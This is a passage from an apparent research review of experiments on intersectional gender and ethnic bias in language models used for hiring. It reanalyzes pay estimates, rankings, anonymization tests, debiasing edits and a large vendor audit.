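Employers can also ask a model to suggest pay or suitable jobs for a candidate, or to write a short recommendation for the next interviewer. Experiments on these tasks often include Arab, Asian, Hispanic, Turkish or Indian candidates, whom many scoring experiments leave out.

### Acceptance emails and lists of names

The early experiments used models that have since been replaced, and gave them little more than an applicant's first name. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024), An, Acquaye and colleagues (not the team that scored resumes with GPT-3.5) asked five models to email an applicant the outcome of their application. The prompt did not give the outcome, so the model had to choose one. The experiment used 50 first names for each of six groups and varied the job and the applicant's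 stated level of qualification.

The table shows the percentage of emails that accepted the applicant. The last two columns compare the gender gap among Black or Hispanic applicants with the gap among White applicants, in percentage points.

| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Hispanic men | Hispanic women | Black–White interaction | Hispanic–White interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
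| Mistral 7B | 57.2 | 54.9 | 55.9 | 57.2 | 54.9 | 57.0 | +3.5 | +4.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.5 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 47.4 | 49.0 | +1.1 | +1.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.1 | 34.0 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 30.4 | 32.3 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26.7 | 26.6 | 27.2 | 28.1 | 27.0 | 26.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.1 | 27.2 | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.5 | 28.2 | −1.2 | +1.7 |

Acceptance rates were lowest for Hispanic men in only three of the five models, although An, Acquaye and colleagues describe them as "uniformly lowest". The interactions in the last two rows could easily be due to chance, because those models wrote far fewer emails.

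Mistral's results for Black and White applicants come close to the invented crossed pattern. White men and Black women tie for the highest acceptance rate, while the overall gaps by race and by gender are only half a percentage point each. Nearly all of this interaction comes from applicants the prompt called "somewhat qualified". Among them, Mistral accepted 52.8% of White men, 42.9% of White women, 48.6% of Black men and 51.2% of Black women. It accepted almost every applicant the prompt called highly qualified, so names could make little difference in that group.

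*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B lists of eight first names, one for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups, and asked which candidate best suited a job. It repeated this 400 times for each of 40 occupations. GPT-3.5 chose White women most often in 28 occupations and White men in 10. For Llama 3, the figures were 26 and 5. Black women came first in no occupation with GPT-3.5 and in one with Llama 3. These counts cannot show an interaction between gender and ethnicity because they record only which group came first, and a group that was a close second in every occupation would score zero.

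### Pay estimates

The same two models favored a different group when Nghiem and colleagues asked them to recommend a salary for one candidate at a time. Given only a name and a job, GPT-3.5 offered White men the most in all nine occupations where the groups differed significantly, and Llama 3 did so in nine out of ten. For surgeons, Llama 3 offered White men 13.3% more than the average and Black women 10.2% less. In occupations with a significant gender gap, adding a biography without gendered words reduced Llama 3's typical gap from 3.75% to 1.17%. Differences between groups defined by both gender and ethnicity still reached 5%.

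Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 full resumes, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for every version. Each model played two roles, a regular recruiter working under time pressure and a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, and in every ethnic group. The senior role significantly narrowed the gender gap only in GPT-3.5.

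The table shows how many dollars more the models in the regular role estimated for men than for women.

| Model | Arab | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Native American | White | Black–White interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,105 | 1,196 | 920 | 1,039 | 1,428 | 1,102 | +182 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 878 | 690 | 1,175 | 1,066 | 659 | 927 | −248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,638 | 1,917 | 2,326 | 2,117 | 1,646 | 1,898 | −428 |
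| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,407 | 2,625 | 1,684 | 1,813 | 1,960 | 1,997 | +313 |
| Mistral 7B | 2,528 | 2,031 | 2,944 | 1,846 | 2,365 | 958 | −1,986 |

A negative interaction means women trail men by more among Black candidates than among White ones. Keita and colleagues did not test these interactions. If the gaps vary independently between groups, their published intervals imply a standard error of about $900 for Mistral's interaction and $200 to $700 for the others. Only Mistral's is more than two standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence given five models and several ethnic groups to compare. Mistral estimated $1,800 more for Black men than for White men, and about the same for Black and White women, so its interaction does not look like a penalty for Black men.

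The interaction between gender and ethnicity is more reliable than the ethnic gaps themselves, because the line about memberships and languages differs between ethnic groups but is the same for men and women within a group. Its effect therefore largely cancels out of the interaction, but not out of a comparison between Black and White men. The Black versions mention engineering societies and science mentoring, which a model could reasonably treat as qualifications.

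Two of the largest apparent differences between combined groups probably come from how the experimenters collected the data. In the senior role, DeepSeek's answers for Arab women came from a separate, later run. The gender gap in that role was $3,225 for Arab candidates and at most $1,589 for any other group, which looks like a special penalty for Arab women. Llama's gender gaps in the senior role were unusually large for Native American and White candidates, and those answers also came from a second run. The median estimate in that run was $66,200, compared with $108,000 in the main run.

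Keita and colleagues ranked the twelve versions by estimated salary, leaving out the combinations with such reruns. On average, all six male groups ranked above all six female groups, with Asian men first and White women last. This order fits none of the theories of double disadvantage, because gender mattered far more than ethnicity and White women did worst.

### Separating names from wording

The male and female versions also differed in wording. Men might be a "senior manager" or "board committee chair", while women might be a "people manager" or "team lead". The extra experiment on 300 resumes, which crossed the name line (name, title and pronouns) with the wording, separates the two influences. Let *S*(name, wording) be the average salary estimate, with M for male and F for female:

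name effect = ½ × [*S*(M, M) − *S*(F, M) + *S*(M, F) − *S*(F, F)]

wording effect = ½ × [*S*(M, M) − *S*(M, F) + *S*(F, M) − *S*(F, F)]

The two effects add up to *S*(M, M) − *S*(F, F), the gap between the original male and female versions. The table gives both effects in dollars for the four models tested. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 by the time of these tests.

| Model | Name, regular role | Wording, regular role | Name, senior role | Wording, senior role |
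|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −329 | +824 | −152 | +1,182 |
| DeepSeek | +1,208 | +842 | +403 | +1,337 |
| Llama | +1,171 | +2,059 | +1,731 | +1,463 |
| Mistral | +911 | +1,904 | +368 | +2,245 |

Male wording raised the pay estimate significantly in all eight cases. A male name line raised it significantly in three models for the regular role, but only in Llama for the senior role. In GPT-4o-mini, the wording accounted for the whole gap.

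The wording effect is not purely a response to gender. Chairing a board committee suggests more seniority than leading a team, so an employer might pay more for it whatever the candidate's name. The name effect is better evidence of gender bias, but the experiment covered only Black and White candidates and averaged over the two groups, so it cannot show whether that effect differs between them.

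### Why a model can favor women in a score and men in a pay estimate

A suitability score is a judgment about the candidate, while a pay estimate can also be a prediction about the labor market. Keita and colleagues told the models to "predict" a salary. Web text contains much evidence that men earn more, so a model could rate a woman above a man and still predict lower pay for her. Post-training may also have changed models' judgments of candidates more than their salary estimates.

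The experiments by Nghiem and colleagues give this explanation some support, because the same two models preferred White women as hires and recommended the highest salaries for White men. The word "predict" cannot be the whole reason, since the researchers asked the models to recommend a salary. The task format may also have contributed, because the models chose from a list of eight people when hiring but considered a single person when recommending a salary.

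The explanation fits ethnicity less well. White men have long earned more than Black men in the United States, as King's income figures for 1984 showed, but in the regular role DeepSeek's pay estimates were $1,271 higher for Black men than for White men. The extra memberships on the Black versions might explain this difference.

Even when only names signaled gender, GPT-3.5 scored women higher in the experiment with 361,000 resumes but offered them less pay in Nghiem and colleagues' test with gender-neutral biographies. Women got lower offers in every occupation with a significant gap except rapper, and these gaps averaged 0.73%. But the two experiments used different names and candidate descriptions. A better test would give one model the same resumes and ask for a score, a fair salary and the salary the person would probably receive. If men led only on the probable salary, the model would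 be describing the labor market, but if they also led on the fair salary, it would be recommending unequal pay.

These opposite gaps do not cancel out for candidates. An employer who used one such model both to screen candidates and to set pay could advance more women and then offer them less pay than equally qualified men.

### Job suggestions and written recommendations

Keita and colleagues also asked each model for ten suitable job titles. The first title was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men, a small difference that could come from the managerial phrases in the male wording. The male and female lists shared few exact titles, but this is weak evidence of a gender effect. In a check on eight resumes, GPT-4o-mini's lists for men and women overlapped as much as two lists it produced from the same prompt.

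In their short recommendations, the models used a larger share of warm adjectives for women and a larger share of assertive ones for men. Keita and colleagues note that Wan and colleagues (2023) had found a similar pattern in reference letters that models wrote. In Keita and colleagues' experiment, the models were mostly repeating adjectives from the resumes. When only the name line changed, just one of 16 estimates for warm and assertive adjectives was significant. In that case, GPT-4o-mini used slightly fewer assertive adjectives for men.

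The recommendations show no clear sign of traits specific to one combination of gender and ethnicity. In GPT-4o-mini's regular role, 22.4% of the adjectives for Asian men and 21.5% of those for Asian women were assertive, compared with 20.3% for White men and 19.0% for White women. This contradicts the stereotype of Asians as unassertive, and the gender gap was close to one percentage point in all six ethnic groups. But counting assertive and warm words would miss more specific stereotypes, such as the students' descriptions of Latino men as macho or Middle Eastern women as oppressed.

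Stories give a model more freedom. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, analyzed 500,000 outputs from five older models, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0. The prompts did not mention race or gender. Some described two people of unequal standing, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. Shieh and colleagues inferred the characters' race from their names and gender mainly from pronouns, and calculated

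subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters / group's share of dominant characters

A ratio above 1 means the group appears more often in the weaker role. For Asian women, the median ratio was 3.75 in stories about work and 0.45 in stories about learning. For White men, the ratio at work was 0.69. Asian women were mostly star students in class but subordinates at work, which resembles the stereotype of Asians as intelligent but unassertive. However, women in general showed the same reversal, so it is not by itself evidence of a stereotype specific to Asian women. The measure records roles rather than traits, so a patient in a story about a doctor counts as subordinate even if the story does not present the patient as incompetent.

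### Caste and region in India

US ethnic categories leave out caste, which many Indian surnames signal. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects, with other surnames. They paired the surnames with men's and women's first names and had four recent models score resumes under these names for jobs in fields such as medicine, law and software. The surname group had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting.

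Scores for individual names could still differ widely. GPT-OSS-120B scored a software resume that lacked two qualifications at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is in the protected group, and at 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Roy and colleagues picked out such cases after the main analysis and found others in the opposite direction, so these differences suggest unstable scoring more than caste bias.

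The same models showed a clearer imbalance when they generated names for workers. Surnames from the protected groups made up 8% to 11% of the names, although these groups are about 29% of India's population. Women's names made up at most 0.24% of the names for orthopedic surgeons and at least 91% of those for obstetricians and gynecologists. A model can therefore associate groups with jobs very unevenly without a detectable difference in average resume scores.

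Roy and colleagues cite earlier Indian studies with conflicting results. Zaveri and Shah (2025) found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while Rao and colleagues (2025) found no significant effect when they changed names associated with gender, caste or region in interview transcripts. None of these results shows whether a caste penalty differs between men and women.

Roy and colleagues also tested American names from ten combinations of gender and ethnicity. They found 29 significant differences between pairs of groups, all in one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra. The model gave the same orthopedic surgeon's resume a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Those groups differ in both gender and ethnicity, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects or show whether they interact.

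### What remains after the names are gone

Removing names before screening may not prevent bias if a model wrote or summarized the resume, because the name may already have influenced the text. Leininger, Veit and colleagues tested this in German in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026). They took 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching company and had models write a resume for each profile under 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women.

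They then deleted the names and personal details and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. They trained a simple classifier on the remaining words to predict whether the original name was male or female, and another to predict whether it was German or Turkish. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Model that wrote the resumes | Gender guessed correctly | German or Turkish guessed correctly |
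|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

The strongest clue to gender was "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often for women. GPT-4o-mini preferred the masculine equivalent, "Fachmann", for men, and this word remained distinguishable after its ending was neutralized. Lists of assertive and communal words showed no consistent gender difference, so checking only for familiar stereotypes would have missed the clue.

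An employer who uses a model to rewrite or summarize applications should therefore remove names before that step, not only before the final screening. The experiment shows that the remaining clues are available to a screening model, but not that the model would use them.

The near-chance results for Turkish names are only partly reassuring because the profiles contained no employers, schools or dates, which real resumes often include, along with languages and memberships. Leininger and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2026), who found that subtle cultural markers in anonymized resumes can still lead to unequal results.

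Testing gender and origin separately can also miss words whose frequency depends on the combination of the two. Suppose a model used a certain word in 60% of resumes for Turkish women and German men, and in 40% of those for Turkish men and German women. The word would appear in half of the resumes for each gender and each origin, so it would help neither classifier, but a screening model could still respond to it.

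## How the design of a test changes its result

GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores than men in one experiment and lower salaries in another. Part of the disagreement between hiring experiments may therefore come from the tests rather than the models. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) argues that it matters whether a model judges people one at a time or side by side.

Lukk gave 14 models invented requests for charitable aid under Asian, Black, Hispanic and White names. When the models rated each request from 1 to 5, Black claimants received 0.09 points more than White claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also did slightly better. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind White claimants, while Black and White claimants were about level. These gaps are tiny, but if the reversal for Asian claimants also occurs in hiring, rating and ranking experiments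 could produce opposite results for the same model.

### A reversal that did not appear in hiring

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. For each field, they took 12 nameless profiles and tried each with 40 names, five for every combination of two genders and four racial groups. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four profiles at a time.

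The main test, fixed before data collection, was whether the gap between Black and White names in hiring differed between rating and ranking. The gap differed by 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. None of the 36 simpler planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests.

The table shows some of the gaps between Black and White names. Positive numbers favor Black names.

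| Test | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating (points) | +0.047 | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Lending, rating (points) | +0.045 | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Triage, rating (points) | +0.003 | −0.015 to 0.021 |
| Hiring, yes or no (percentage points) | −0.2 | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Hiring, ranking (places) | +0.03 | −0.15 to 0.20 |

On its own, the lending result would have a p-value of roughly 0.002, but with 36 tests the threshold for the strongest result to be significant is about 0.0014. The ratings therefore suggest, but do not confirm, a small preference for Black names in hiring and lending, about half the size of the one Lukk found.

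The yes-or-no result is less informative than its narrow interval suggests. Each racial group received 600 hiring decisions, so a gap of 0.2 percentage points is about one decision. Names almost never changed an answer, probably because few of the 12 profiles were borderline.

### How large an effect the test could have missed

Vohra and Ravikiran tested how sensitive their analysis was by adding disparities of known size to the triage rankings and trying to recover them. One unit in the table equals about one place in the ranking.

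| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis found the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. Lukk's ranking gap of 0.067 is small enough that the same analysis could miss it.

They therefore also ran equivalence tests, which ask whether the data rule out effects beyond a chosen limit. As limits they chose Lukk's gaps, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 places. The first 150 sets of hiring candidates were too few, so they added 600 more. With all 750, the gap in ranking was 0.008 places with a standard error of 0.027, and the largest gap compatible with the data was

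0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052 places

This figure is below 0.067, so a ranking gap as large as Lukk's is unlikely in hiring. The corresponding figure for hiring ratings was 0.084 points, just below the limit of 0.090. The rankings in lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a gap of Lukk's size. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they added the 600 sets after seeing the first result.

Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's materials on their five models. Both gaps had the same direction as before, but neither differed clearly from zero. The aid requests may therefore produce the reversal. Another possible cause is that Lukk's ranking prompt required a strict order, while Vohra and Ravikiran's allowed ties.

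The paper does not estimate whether gender and race interact, although its data could be used to do so because the design includes all eight combinations of the two. Its 36 comparisons set Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women against men, each in three fields and three formats. The "interactions" in the paper are between a group and a format.

The Black–White gap in hiring ratings has a standard error of 0.023 points, so a rough calculation puts the standard error of the interaction at about 0.046. The experiment could reliably detect an interaction of about 0.13 points or more, or 0.10 standard deviations. The pass rates that An and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 imply an interaction of only about 0.05 standard deviations, so even a full analysis of these ratings could easily miss an effect of that size.

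### Comparing the highest and lowest groups

The profiles came from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which put names associated with Black, Hispanic and White men and women on each profile and had four models score it. The hiring test used a scale from 0 to 100. A natural summary of the scores is the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the six groups. As with the impact ratio, though, chance alone makes groups look more unequal when there are more of them.

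If the scores vary at random with a distribution function *F*, the expected gap among *k* groups is

E(*R*ₖ) = ∫ [1 − *F*(*x*)ᵏ − (1 − *F*(*x*))ᵏ] d*x*

When groups' scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of four groups is 1.82 times the gap between two groups. It is 2.25 times as large for six groups and 2.52 times for eight. If two calls with the same resume typically differ by 4 points, the highest and lowest of six groups will typically differ by 9. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues took a ratio of 2.4 for substantial bias.

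The corrected method shuffles the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checks how often the shuffled data produce as large a gap between group averages. Of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt, four showed a significant gap after correction, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, 1.44 to 2.67 points below the highest group. This could be an intersectional effect, but separate advantages for women and for minority candidates would also put White men last. With five names per group, the particular names used could also explain the gaps.

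This result fits better with Vohra and Ravikiran's than it first appears, because a gap of 2 points out of 100 is about 0.08 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is close to the smallest effect they could reliably detect with their hiring ratings.

### When a model recognizes the test

Lukk compared transparent sets of requests, identical except for the names, with disguised sets in which the claimants' circumstances also differed. When asked to divide $10,000, the typical model split the money equally in every transparent set that varied race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average racial gap was $36 in transparent sets and $121 in disguised ones. Some of that increase may be noise, because the average uses the absolute size of each model's gap, which random variation pushes above zero.

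Lukk tested race and gender together only in transparent sets. Nearly every model gave all four claimants the same amount, so the results do not show how these models treat the combinations when requests differ.

Vohra and Ravikiran found a similar pattern in rankings that allowed ties. The models tied every set of candidates who differed only in race. They also tied every set who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, which suggests that they were responding to the otherwise identical content and not specifically to race.

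Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the models recognized the test by showing them the earlier requests in a new session and asking what the requests were for, once with a list of possible answers and once without.

| Candidates in the set | Chose "fairness test" from a list | Described one in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical except for race | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 89% |
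| Different applications, different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, same race and gender | 74% | 5% |

Models often chose "fairness test" even for sets with no demographic contrast, so the list of options itself seems to prompt that answer. The models' own descriptions are a better guide, and they imply that disguising a test makes it harder to recognize. But recognition and identical content always occurred together, so the experiment cannot show which caused the ties.

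A finding of no bias in a transparent comparison is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. The model may have no preference, it may have recognized the test, or it may give identical applications the same rank. Only the first would protect real applicants, whose applications always differ in some way.

Models are less likely to recognize a fairness test when they see one resume at a time. When shown a single application, the models never described the request in their own words as a fairness test. Recognition is therefore unlikely to explain the near-zero gaps that Gao and colleagues found for some newer models. Wang and colleagues used pairs of candidates with different qualifications, which helps to hide the test's purpose, but the explicit labels for race, gender and disability may have revealed it.

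### Order, answer format and mismatched resumes

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places. This position effect was 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings (0.049), but the data are not enough to confirm that it is larger.

Roy and colleagues found the opposite preference in four other models. All four picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first.

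To correct for a position effect, researchers have to rotate the order of the candidates so that each combination of race and gender appears equally often in each position. They cannot assume that being listed first helps, because the direction of the effect varies.

The type of answer a test asks for also affects its result. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's resume, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But when asked for a yes or no, the model still shortlisted every version, so a yes-or-no test would rarely detect the much smaller effect of a name.

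Vohra and Ravikiran also describe an error in their own experiment. When they reworded the rating instructions, scores for Black names appeared to fall by 0.32 points. But the schedule that assigned names to profiles had accidentally put more of the Black names on weak applications. In the original test, the applications with Black names averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points. A similar accident affecting only Black men's names would look like an intersectional penalty.

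### Realistic prompts and fairness instructions

Most of these tests use short, artificial prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used prompts more like those an employer would write. They put names associated with Black and White men and women on 111 real resumes from information technology workers and asked models whether to interview each candidate.

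Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal, and another told it not to discriminate for or against disadvantaged groups. With simple prompts, the racial and gender gaps were close to zero.

Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, job locations and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's text, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points, and the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and favored Black and female candidates.

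Some of the fairness seen with the simple prompt may have been a ceiling effect. Mistral recommended interviews for 87% of candidates with that prompt, which left little room for a preference to show, and for 40% with the realistic prompt. If the same preference acted on the log-odds in both cases, the gap between groups would roughly double. It grew more than fivefold, so the added context probably had an effect beyond creating more borderline cases.

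Asking for a brief explanation before the decision removed the racial gap in the three commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, so an employer who read only the explanations would not notice the bias. In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated reason for accepting Tamika Williams was that her technical skills from military work were transferable. Its stated reasons for rejecting Todd Baker, who had the same resume, included a lack of experience at modern technology companies. The two names differ in both race and gender, so the example cannot show which mattered.

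### Removing race and gender separately

Karvonen and Marks also changed the models from the inside. At each layer, a model represents the text as a list of numbers, *v*. They averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and texts about White people, and used the difference to define a race direction, *u*_race. They found a gender direction, *u*_gender, in the same way. Then they moved every representation to the midpoint, *b*, along both directions:

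*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u*_race − *b*_race) *u*_race − (*v*·*u*_gender − *b*_gender) *u*_gender

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. It worked even when the resume signaled race through a college affiliation instead of a name. General knowledge scores fell by less than half a point in two of the four models and by up to 3.7 points in the others. Gemma 3 12B also recommended 67.0% of candidates, compared with 53.5% in the realistic setting. Closing a 12-point gap would not require an increase that large, so the edit also changed other parts of the model's judgment.

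The edit may also remove an interaction, depending on how the model produces it. If a later layer combines separate signals for "Black" and "male", neutralizing both signals should remove the interaction. But a model may have learned a distinct representation for Black men from web text. Part of that representation could lie outside both directions and remain after the edit, as in the algebra for word embeddings above.

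Karvonen and Marks leave intersectional bias to future work. Their separate results for race and gender cannot show whether it exists. For example, if a model favored Black women and white men equally, the two preferences would cancel out in both the race gap and the gender gap.

One possible remedy is to edit a third direction:

*u*_interaction ∝ (Black women + White men) − (Black men + White women)

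Here each group is treated as its average representation. Four averages can differ in only three independent ways, so removing all three would make them equal. The model could still respond to differences that the averages do not capture.

An older paper, *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021), offers some support for including combined groups. The researchers trained a classifier to tell nurses from surgeons by their biographies, then grouped people by gender, wealth of home country or both. For each group, they measured how much the share of true cases the classifier recognized differed from the overall share. The largest difference was 35 percentage points in the untreated model, 29 points when they removed the two attributes separately, and 24 points when they removed the combinations as well. But the average difference was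 slightly smaller with separate removal, and a second task, detecting hate speech, also gave mixed results. The study used a small model and did not examine race in the biographies, so it is only indirect evidence about hiring models.

Editing a model to reduce bias on one attribute can also change its bias on another. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that interventions aimed at stereotypes about education reduced gender bias but increased racial bias. A developer who makes such an edit therefore needs to measure all the combinations of attributes again.

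### The wording of the job advertisement

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi changed the job advertisement instead of the resume. Six small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, acted as recruiters and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The prompt stated the candidate's gender or race and gave no background beyond an interest in new jobs.

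One set of job advertisements used inclusive language, such as a welcome to underrepresented candidates. The other set advertised the same jobs with phrases like "seamless cultural fit", which research on elite hiring links to exclusion.

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | Exclusionary wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
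| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

Black candidates lost the most under the exclusionary wording, but their average advantage over White candidates fell from 1.29 points to 0.09 and did not become a disadvantage. On average, the wording removed a preference for minority candidates without reversing it. Mistral was an exception and scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones. An audit could therefore find a large racial preference or almost none, depending on which advertisement it used.

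In the gender test, women scored 6.72 for advertisements with assertive wording and 7.53 for those with cooperative wording, while men scored 6.85 and 7.11. Kitahara and Yamaguchi emphasize that only the change for women was significant, a weak form of argument that Data Colada warns about. The relevant figure is the 0.55-point difference between the two changes, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi did not test directly.

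The recruiter experiments tested race and gender separately. A follow-up combined them, but there the models played job seekers and rated their own interest in the job. With exclusionary wording, models playing Black women and Black men gave nearly equal ratings (6.80 and 6.78), and race and gender did not interact significantly with either wording (p = 0.21 and 0.62). Kitahara and Yamaguchi suggest that the racially coded wording may have left little room for gender to matter, which could explain the contrast with An and colleagues and with Wilson and Caliskan. The p-values also do not show how large an interaction the test could have missed, and the follow-up measured simulated job seekers' interest rather than hiring decisions.

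### What a sound intersectional test needs

A sound test reports the average score or selection rate for every combination of gender and ethnicity. It also reports the interaction between gender and ethnicity, with an uncertainty interval, so readers can see whether the data rule out an interaction large enough to matter.

Each combination needs many names. If names within a group differ in their effect on scores by a standard deviation of *τ*, and each group has *n* names, the names alone give the interaction a standard error of

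2*τ*/√*n*

If *τ* is one point, the standard error with five names per group is 0.9 points, however many resumes the experiment uses. With a hundred names per group, it falls to 0.2. Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no variation between names in their ratings, so five may sometimes be enough, but researchers cannot know this in advance. They also need to vary how common the names are, because name frequency alone can produce a gap.

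The test should use several formats, including the one the employer will use. It should have realistic prompts and enough borderline candidates for a preference to affect decisions. Candidates shown together should have different qualifications, and the test should rotate their order and which name appears on which resume.

Finally, a planted control should contain the kind of effect the study is looking for. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a simple difference between groups. To check whether an analysis can detect a penalty specific to Black men, researchers could lower only those candidates' recorded scores by a known amount and see whether the analysis recovers the interaction between race and gender. This would test the statistics, but not whether the model picked up race and gender from the names. To test that, researchers could tell the model to favor one combination of race and gender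 and see whether its answers change.

The experiments by An and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Vohra and Ravikiran each meet only some of these requirements.

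## Deployed systems, human reviewers and legal audits

The experiments described so far show how models respond to test resumes, but not what happens to real applicants when an employer uses one. Public evidence on that is scarce, and almost none of the evidence on deployed language models separates applicants by both gender and ethnicity. The largest public record of automated hiring decisions comes from a different kind of software.

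### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for large employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

The pymetrics tool has applicants play short computer games that measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. It then recommends every applicant who scores above 0.5. Because the tool is not a language model and does not read resumes, the records can't show whether stereotypes from web text affect hiring, but they do show how an audit can miss a disparity.

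Across all jobs, the tool recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled results that also raised no concern.

US guidelines apply to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the comparison for each position. They flagged a position if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of positions tested. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. About 26% of applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people went to positions flagged for adverse impact on their own group.

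The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out in the average. The summary's claim that these tools "increase racial bias" goes beyond the evidence, because the study did not measure how the same employers would have chosen without the tool and had no independent measure of how well applicants suited the jobs.

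An appendix to the paper does report combinations of gender and race. The table shows percentages.

| Group | Applicants recommended | Positions flagged | Applications sent to flagged positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 58.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| White women | 58.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Hispanic men | 56.8 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Hispanic women | 56.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Asian men | 54.1 | 5.2 | 19.5 |
| Asian women | 51.9 | 6.7 | 19.6 |
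| Black men | 52.0 | 9.7 | 35.4 |
| Black women | 53.0 | 8.5 | 43.8 |

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the racial disparities are similar for men and women. The rates pooled across jobs give an interaction between race and gender of +1.1 percentage points for Black applicants and −2.1 for Asian applicants, each compared with White applicants. With so many applications, neither is likely to be due to chance. But men and women may apply for different jobs, and pooling can then create or hide an interaction, just as it hid the racial gaps.

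The last column is also hard to compare with the 26% for Black applicants as a whole, because the analysis of combined groups compares each group with the most-recommended combination of gender and race, which is usually a higher benchmark.

A better estimate would calculate the interaction within each position *j* and then average the results:

interaction = Σ *w*ⱼ × [(Black women − Black men)ⱼ − (White women − White men)ⱼ]

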